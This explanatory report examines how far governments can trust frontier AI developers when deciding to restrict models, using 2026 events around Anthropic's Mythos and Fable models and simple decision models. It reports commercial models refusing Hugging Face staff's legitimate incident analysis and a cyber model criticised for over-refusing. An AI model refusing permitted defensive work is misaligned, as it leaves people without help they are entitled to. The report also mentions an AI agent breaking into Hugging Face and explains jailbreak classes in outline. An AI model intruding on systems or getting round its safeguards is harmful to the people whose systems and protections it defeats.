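# Trust in AI developers and government intervention in frontier AI regulation

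## Who builds, tests and can restrict frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, orders and agreements by which governments limit such models. Their developers, the companies that train them and decide on their release, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and a few others. Officials who consider restricting a model get much of their evidence from its developer, so their decision depends partly on how much they trust that company. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide.

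The trade magazine R&D World (2026) cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. The closest thing to an official US federal definition of a frontier model is the "covered frontier model" in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Trump told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, to set the threshold. The definition therefore depends only on hacking ability, and because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a given model qualifies.

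### Why skill at finding flaws serves attackers and defenders

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers never intended. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the mistake. Someone who defends a bank's systems and someone who wants to rob the bank start with the same work. Both read code, look for mistakes, and often write an exploit to find out whether a mistake is real and how bad it is. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender reports the flaw for repair and the thief uses it. A request to an AI model usually covers only the shared work, so its wording seldom shows whether a defender or a thief sent it.

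Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes security flaws found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it chained several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers, who fixed them. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let the company prove later what it had found without helping attackers now.

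These are a developer's claims about its own product, though the repaired flaws can be inspected and other organisations obtained their own results. According to R&D World, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with the model's help, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws across the company's partners, each useful to whichever attacker or defender found it first.

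### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners.

The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds safeguards outside it. A classifier, which is a smaller AI system, monitors the exchange and blocks the answer when the request or the output looks harmful. The developer also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. No single safeguard is reliable, so Anthropic relies on the combination to make misuse difficult.

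Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer that wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The harmless requests that get blocked often come from defenders, because their ordinary work looks most like an attack.

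A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets only into the safety margin and produces something that was probably harmless. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that making any model completely jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

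If that is right, an official learns little from the mere fact that a jailbreak exists. The capability gain matters more. This is what the jailbroken model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow, and measuring it means running the same task on weaker models and comparing the results. Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to grade the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act.

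### The forms a restriction takes

A capability restriction is any limit on what a model will do, who may use it or when it is available, regardless of who imposes it. Each main form of restriction occurred in 2026.

- Refusal. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reported that its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as requests to bypass a login system.
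- Vetted access. Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale and offered it only to chosen organisations.
- Delayed release. OpenAI held back its model Astra in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).
- Withdrawal. On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release.
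- A ban on a class of user. The US order of the same day covered foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States.

The ban led directly to the June withdrawal. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

A trusted-access programme releases a model only to vetted users. Anthropic announced one, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners were to use the model on their own systems and on open-source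 code, and to share what they learned where they could. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

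By October Anthropic had made Glasswing part of a wider scheme with three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individual researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic is more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, so officials have a say in which customers receive it.

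OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, has had two tiers since 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer screening that blocks cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because the model itself was still trained to refuse. The specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing requests.

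OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can also build the models into their own products, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for essential services.

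### What each party can know and do

Developers know the most about their models and are the first to act. They have access to the models without safeguards, and they can change a classifier or stop a release without asking anyone's permission.

The large cloud companies have several roles. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their platforms, and all three joined Glasswing. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, while Google and Microsoft train models that compete with it. Their staff are well placed to find weaknesses, and Amazon researchers found the bypass of Fable 5 that led to the June order. But these companies have a financial stake in what follows from their findings. Some commentary on the episode also has ties to them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that the company's founder,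 Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 its parent institute, NIST, announced further agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, a level of access that few people outside a developer have. CAISI cannot block a release, and its access depends on the developers' consent.

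CAISI is also small. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its budget at $10 million a year and reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. The government has since renamed the body CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title, but this report uses the older name for consistency.

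The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government with a budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times as large. It also tests models by agreement with developers, and it has no authority over when an American company releases a model in the United States.

The power to restrict models belongs to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS can use an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without writing a general rule. BIS and CAISI both answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS is not a laboratory, but the law does not require it to wait for a CAISI evaluation before it acts.

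The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies. Under the June executive order, the NSA director consults the national cyber director, among other officials, on the threshold for a covered frontier model. The office can influence that decision but does not have the final say.

The security community consists of the researchers, security officers and vendors who find, report and fix software flaws. They know how attacks work in practice, which anyone judging a capability gain needs to know. They can publish and persuade, but they cannot restrict models. Since July they have also been able to report suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for such reports.

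### The information problem

None of these parties has all the information relevant to a decision to restrict a model. The developer has the model without its safeguards, its training history and records of what users ask for. It also earns money if the model stays on sale. The state may hold classified information about which adversaries are active and what they are attempting. It does not have to share this with the developer, and it shares the results of the NSA's benchmark only "as appropriate".

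Outside researchers often have only the released product. When it refuses a request, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard has stepped in. OpenAI's figures give an idea of the gap: someone testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen almost nothing but refusals on tasks that a model built on it completed 95% of the time. (Some of that difference comes from extra training, so it does not measure the hidden skill exactly.)

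Outsiders face a further obstacle to verification, which means checking a developer's claim without relying on the developer's word. Developers can hire independent evaluators but, as the Associated Press noted, they can also limit what those evaluators see or choose not to use them.

In August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework, a developer that passes cannot show the public what the test required, and critics cannot check whether the test is weak.

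### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- Late May: The White House abruptly postpones an executive order on frontier AI, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.
- 2 June: Trump signs a nearly identical order, number 14409.
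- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- 12 June: The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them worldwide.
- 26 June: The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifts the controls after 18 days.
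- 1 July: Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again to users globally.
- July: OpenAI releases its GPT-5.6 models widely, after a preview that *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls government-mandated.
- 3 August: The White House declares its voluntary testing framework final.
- Early August: OpenAI delays Astra.
- 10 August: OpenAI opens the Blue and Red tiers of Daybreak.
- 29 September: Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
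- 4 October: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic launches its three-tier access scheme for security work.
- 8 November: The Associated Press reports on CAISI's informal line to the White House.
- 3 December: Officials and the Accord's signatories agree on an external auditor for each company by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

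## What it means to trust an AI developer

An official who cannot check a developer's evidence has to decide how far to rely on the developer. In everyday use, "trust" refers to several different things, and the official needs different evidence for each.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". One of her examples is a shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers may have to go on buying there. They can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because poisonings would ruin his profits, even if they don't believe he cares about them. They trust him only if they also count on his goodwill. Only trust can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock, so if he had slept in one day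 he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them.

A government can rely on an AI company in the same way. It might expect the company to report a serious flaw only because hiding one could ruin a share sale. Anthropic and OpenAI were both exploring stock-market listings in June 2026, according to an agency report in The Free Press Journal.

The political theorist Russell Hardin made self-interest part of trust. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which the digital-records project InterPARES Trust reproduces, he wrote that we trust people because we think they value their relationship with us and so have their own reasons to take our interests into account. He called this encapsulated interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* objects with the case of an employer who treats his female staff well only because he likes having them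 around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Baier's account also has problems, because people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

Hardin's account is easier for a government to use when dealing with a company. Officials can find out what a company earns and stands to lose, but it is unclear what a large firm's goodwill would consist of. However, encapsulated interest lasts only as long as the relationship is worth keeping, so a company that expects nothing more from an administration has lost that reason to be candid with it.

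Trust is an attitude that assumes the other party has competence, honesty and goodwill. The other party is trustworthy if it actually has these qualities, so an official can trust a developer on good evidence and still be wrong. Baier analyses trust as A trusting B with some valued thing C, and leaving B some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple may mean well, but she has done more than the parents asked. Likewise, an official might accept a company's word on what its model can do but resent its advice on what the law should be.

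Credibility is narrower still. It is how much a particular statement should change a listener's belief, given who makes it and why. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) cites studies at Yale in the 1950s which found that credibility depended on a speaker's expertise and on whether the speaker had a motive to lie. Frontier developers have expertise, but they also have a motive to lie, since they have money at stake in what people believe about their models.

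### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They identify three qualities that make a party seem trustworthy. Ability is skill in the relevant area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Each can be high while the others are low. Their paper presents a model of trust between two individuals, with propositions for others to test, so applying it to a government and a company goes somewhat beyond its intended scope.

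A person can accept a company's ability and still object to its conduct, as David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has done with Anthropic. The Free Press Journal quotes him complaining on a podcast in June 2026 that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", and got everyone worried. Sacks then conceded "some truth to it", because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities.

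Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that he thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. Someone who agrees with him can still doubt that they are good at predicting harm.

Under this definition of integrity, a company's principles must be acceptable to the person judging it, so a company can lose a government official's trust by sticking to principles the official rejects. Anthropic's objections to some military uses of AI, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon, could look like integrity to one official and obstruction to another.

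### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. Such a statement can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome, but the listener has to discount it when their interests diverge.

A costly signal is an action that would be too burdensome for someone who lacked the quality it is meant to show. The burden must be greater for a dishonest party than for an honest one, so a large burden alone is not enough. The BBC talk *A Point of View* describes a shop that promises to take back unwanted purchases, no questions asked. The promise costs a shop with good products little because it expects few returns, but a shop that sold rubbish could not afford to make it.

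A developer's warning about its own model is hard to classify. It may be an admission against interest, like a carmaker announcing that its brakes are faulty. People tend to believe such admissions because they hurt the speaker. But a warning about a model's power also advertises it, because customers will pay for a model that finds flaws other tools miss. The warning may also be a bid for regulation, since a large company with lawyers and a safety team can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than a small rival.

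Sacks made this last charge in October 2025, six months before the Mythos warning, when he was the White House's chief adviser on AI. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025), meaning that it scared people to get rules that suited it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims about the company's positions. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though his firm, Greylock, had invested in it.

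A company's warning can be both sincere and self-serving, so it helps to ask what the company gave up by issuing it and whether outsiders could test its claims.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fluent English. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and released a much smaller one. OpenAI said people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. They also complained that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim without the full model.

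OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had built and published a replica. OpenAI said at the final release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning may still have been right. The delay may have given people time to prepare, and a prediction of harm is hard to test when a precaution comes with it. But the warning was weak evidence when OpenAI made it. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it gave up little by waiting. The harm also depended on what other people would do with fluent text, which no test of the model alone could measure. Amodei and Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and people who doubted their later warnings could point to this one.

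### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made claims that were easier to test. It said its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws, and that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to less careful developers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) later explained that Anthropic had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one.

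Keeping the model off general sale cost Anthropic revenue, whereas OpenAI had not given up revenue with GPT-2. The usage credits for Glasswing partners also cost Anthropic money, though presumably less than their face value, since it pays only for the computing behind them. But the programme also introduced large customers to the model, and Anthropic had already set the prices they would pay once the credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output. R&D World lists OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. The limited release was therefore partly a costly signal and partly a good way to launch an expensive product.

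Outside testing did more to support the warning. A week after the announcement, Digital Today, citing another outlet's account of UK AISI's evaluation, reported that the model had succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reproduces the institute's summary, which describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had become the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. UK AISI does not sell Claude, so its results carry more weight than Anthropic's own, but they do not show whether the model could successfully attack a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

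Most Glasswing partners found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in real software within a month, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison shows the capability gain better than a raw count does, though a more thorough search may explain some of the difference.

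Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical in severity. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would keep their rating.

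Other evidence is less independent than it looks. Mythos Preview came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new academic tests of exploit-writing, but Anthropic had supported the development of both.

The tests and the repaired software show that Anthropic was right about the model's abilities, if not about every count. They reveal little about the company's motives. R&D World reports that the powerful new models alarmed Washington and influenced the executive order of 2 June. Ten days later, the government restricted Anthropic's own models. If the company had wanted rules that would mainly burden its rivals, it failed, but the failure does not rule out that motive. On 26 June its chief rival, OpenAI, limited GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers the administration had approved.

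OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. Such reassurances deserve at least as much scepticism as warnings, because a company that wants to sell a model benefits when people believe the model is safe.

Anthropic had made a clearer admission against its own interest on 22 May. It wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that it would release such models generally once it had developed much stronger safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. The release is consistent with the statement, but an official who had believed the statement had good reason to ask what had changed in that time.

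### Why a developer might tell officials less

Officials also need developers to trust them. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Because the boss is entirely predictable, employees stop bringing bad news. Mayer and colleagues also doubt that employees would confess mistakes to an able, honest manager who has no particular attachment to them, since the manager might use the confession to help the company at their expense.

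A developer that finds a weakness in its own safeguards faces a similar choice. Suppose that it cares only about its own losses. Let *p* be the chance that officials punish it for a voluntary report, and *L* the loss if they do. Let *q* be the chance that the weakness comes out anyway, and *H* the loss if officials learn that the developer hid it. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

*p* × *L* < *q* × *H*.

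Suppose a developer that reports a problem faces a 30% chance of a suspension costing $100 million, which is an expected loss of $30 million. If hiding the problem carries a 10% chance of exposure costing $200 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so the developer stays silent. Officials can change the result by treating companies more gently when they report problems than when they hide them, or by testing more, which makes exposure more likely.

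Anthropic had reason to think *p* was high. By June 2026 the Pentagon had designated it a national-security risk, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and some of Trump's allies were saying the April warning had made closer scrutiny necessary. Other developers could see what had happened to the company that spoke up. Anthropic kept talking to officials, but that is weak evidence of trust because, as Mayer and colleagues point out, people also cooperate with those they distrust when they have no real alternative.

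Developers also have reason to be cautious about sharing details with officials because the details could leak. A detailed account of a jailbreak can show others how to repeat it, and a list of unrepaired software flaws can show attackers what to target. On 22 May Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed flaws, rated high or critical, that it had not yet reported to the people who maintain the software. If such a list leaked through officials, the developer could not undo the damage. A developer can protect itself by sharing less detail, but officials can then check less of what it tells them.

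### More trust or better-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, whereas calls to "rebuild trust" usually assume that more of it would be better. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on auditing, O'Neill gives the opposite example of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than the diseases. A government can make both mistakes with AI developers, by accepting a false reassurance or by dismissing a true warning.

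Opinion polls are little help in deciding whom to trust, O'Neill argues, because they record attitudes that may have nothing to do with the evidence. People usually have to judge a particular claim or commitment, and for that they need evidence of the speaker's honesty, competence, reliability and motives. This evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. Audits and similar checks can supply it indirectly, but only if people without specialist knowledge can use the results. O'Neill notes that public trust in many institutions fell over the same decades in which checks on them multiplied, and she suspects that many of the checks never produced evidence the public could use.

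By the end of May 2026, an official weighing Anthropic's warning had good reason to believe that Mythos Preview found real flaws and to mark down its severity ratings. The official still knew little about why Anthropic had issued the warning, but could start getting the flaws fixed without knowing.

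## How trust changes the decision to restrict a model

Officials often have to decide whether to restrict a model before they know how serious a flaw in its safeguards is. A short calculation can show when their trust in the developer changes that decision. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

Let *p* be the probability that the flaw is severe, and *H* the harm if it is. (Both letters had other meanings in the developer's choice about reporting a weakness.) Let *r* be the share of that harm that a restriction would prevent, and *C* the cost of the restriction, which includes customers' lost work and defenders' lost tools. A government that wants to keep expected losses as low as possible restricts the model if

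*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

The threshold for *p* is therefore *C*/(*rH*). Suppose the harm would be ten times the cost of the restriction (*C*/*H* = 0.10) and the restriction would prevent all of the harm (*r* = 1). The government then restricts the model whenever *p* is above 0.10. After reading an outside researcher's report of a flaw, officials put *p* at 0.30, so they restrict the model if they know nothing else.

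### What a denial is worth

The developer now says the flaw is minor. It would always say this about a minor flaw, so how informative the statement is depends on how often the developer would say the same about a severe one.

Of 100 cases like this one, 30 would involve a severe flaw and 70 a minor one. A developer that denies 20% of severe flaws would make 6 false denials and 70 true ones. After its denial, *p* is 6/76, or about 0.08, and the government does not restrict the model. A developer that denies 80% of severe flaws would make 24 false denials and 70 true ones, so *p* is 24/94, or about 0.26, and the government restricts the model.

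Two officials can therefore agree with everything in the same technical report and still disagree about the restriction. On these numbers, the decision changes when the developer would deny about 26% of severe flaws. Officials only need to judge whether the developer would deny more or less than that share, not its character in general.

If a developer admits that a flaw is severe, the government restricts the model however much it trusts the company. No developer in this example calls a minor flaw severe, so the admission raises *p* to 1. A developer that expects this response has another reason not to admit a severe flaw.

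### What a test can replace

Suppose an independent laboratory tests the safeguards. Sound safeguards pass 95% of the time and faulty ones pass 10%. The table gives *p* after each result.

| Developer | After its denial | After a denial and a pass | After a denial and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies 20% of severe flaws | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Denies 80% of severe flaws | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

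Once officials have the test result, they treat both companies alike, however much they trusted each one beforehand. A pass puts even the distrusted developer well below the 0.10 threshold, and a fail puts even the trusted one far above it. The test has to be fairly good, though, because if more than about 31% of faulty safeguards passed, the distrusted developer would still be above the threshold after a pass.

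It is hard to build a good test for a model that misbehaves only rarely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean results a regulator needs before it should allow a release. The regulator in its example thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would cause harm in one test in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 clean tests. The number rises to 9,204 if the rate is one in 1,000 and to 92,097 if it is one in 10,000, which is beyond existing practice. A low failure rate offers little protection because attackers can keep trying until a failure occurs.

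### When attackers have other tools

If *r* is 0.2 because other models already offer attackers most of the same help, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The distrusted developer's *p* of 0.26 is now below the threshold, so the government does not restrict the model even though it doesn't believe the company. A restriction would prevent expected harm of about 0.05*H* at a cost of 0.10*H*. Trust in the developer no longer affects the decision, because a denial can only lower *p* from 0.30, which is already below the threshold. A failed test would still justify the restriction.

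The value of *r* depends on who the attackers are and how soon they could find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for decisions about open weights, which anyone can download and run. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After a year, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance, so withholding the model delays defenders more. Amateur attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so withholding it still prevents most of their misuse.

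If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, *r* for that state is zero. A restriction can then be worthwhile only because of other attackers or lasting losses, and the government has to weigh these against what defenders lose.

According to Commey, UK AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag in its 2025 evaluations was six to ten months. This suggests that *r* can fall quite quickly after a frontier release. However, nobody has measured how long a particular attacker needs to obtain a substitute and put it to use, which is different from the gap between release dates.

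Commey also examines giving chosen defenders early access to a model, the idea behind trusted-access programmes. This helps only if the defenders install their protections before attackers find a substitute for the model and before its public release. If defenders take two years on average to install protections and attackers take three months on average to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only about 11% of the time.

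In Commey's model, the best policy depends on the assumptions. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them, early access followed by open release in 31.3%, and immediate open release with safeguards in 43.6%. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumed values, and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. Because the percentages depend on the chosen assumptions, they are not the odds that a policy is right.

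Restrictions can also make *C* larger than it first appears. After an AI agent broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

### What the calculation leaves out

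The example treats the denial as a single event, but developers and officials deal with each other repeatedly, so a company may admit a severe flaw today to be believed next year. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies this trade-off for an AI agent that earns money whenever a user hands it a task, but loses future credibility if it overstates its confidence. The user only learns how well the agent performs by handing over the task. Similarly, if officials restrict a model, they may never find out whether the flaw would have caused harm, and a developer they wrongly distrusted has little chance to show that it was honest.

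The example also starts with an outside report, but sometimes only the developer knows about a flaw. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) recounts the economists Grossman and Milgrom's argument that companies have strong reasons to disclose the quality of their products, because sensible buyers assume the worst of those that stay silent. That works only if buyers know there is something to disclose, and officials can't draw conclusions from a developer's silence about a system they have never heard of. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which systems a developer uses internally or what those systems can do.

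Restricting the company may also bring an official a political benefit, *B*. The official then restricts if *p* × *r* × *H* + *B* exceeds *C*. If *B* is half of *C* and *r* is 1, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the official restricts even the trusted developer, whose *p* is 0.08. If the official would instead benefit from leaving the model on sale, *B* is negative, and the official may ignore a real danger. Outsiders who see only the decision cannot easily tell a political motive from sincere distrust.

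The person who reports the flaw may also gain from a restriction. Suppose officials put *p*, the probability that the flaw is severe, at 0.10 before the report and 0.30 after it. That increase implies they think such a report is almost four times as likely when a flaw is severe as when it is minor. If the report came from a rival that was twice as likely to report minor flaws as officials had assumed, *p* should rise only to about 0.18. The rival may still be right, and officials can test its claim just as they can test the developer's denial.

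### Games between users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, use evolutionary game theory to study what happens when regulators have interests of their own. In their model, users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group tend to copy others in the group who are doing better, rather than calculate the best strategy.

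In one of their set-ups, a safe system is worth 4 to a user who adopts it, and the sale is worth 4 to the developer. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding when users adopt the system. It pays 0.5 to enforce the rules and another 0.5 to punish a developer. The payoffs when users adopt are as follows.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
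|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | Less than 4, perhaps a loss | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | Less than 4, perhaps a loss | 4 | 4 |

A lax regulator always does better than a strict one, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop making safe systems. A larger penalty doesn't help, because regulators don't impose it. Users adopt the unsafe system only if it is of some use to them.

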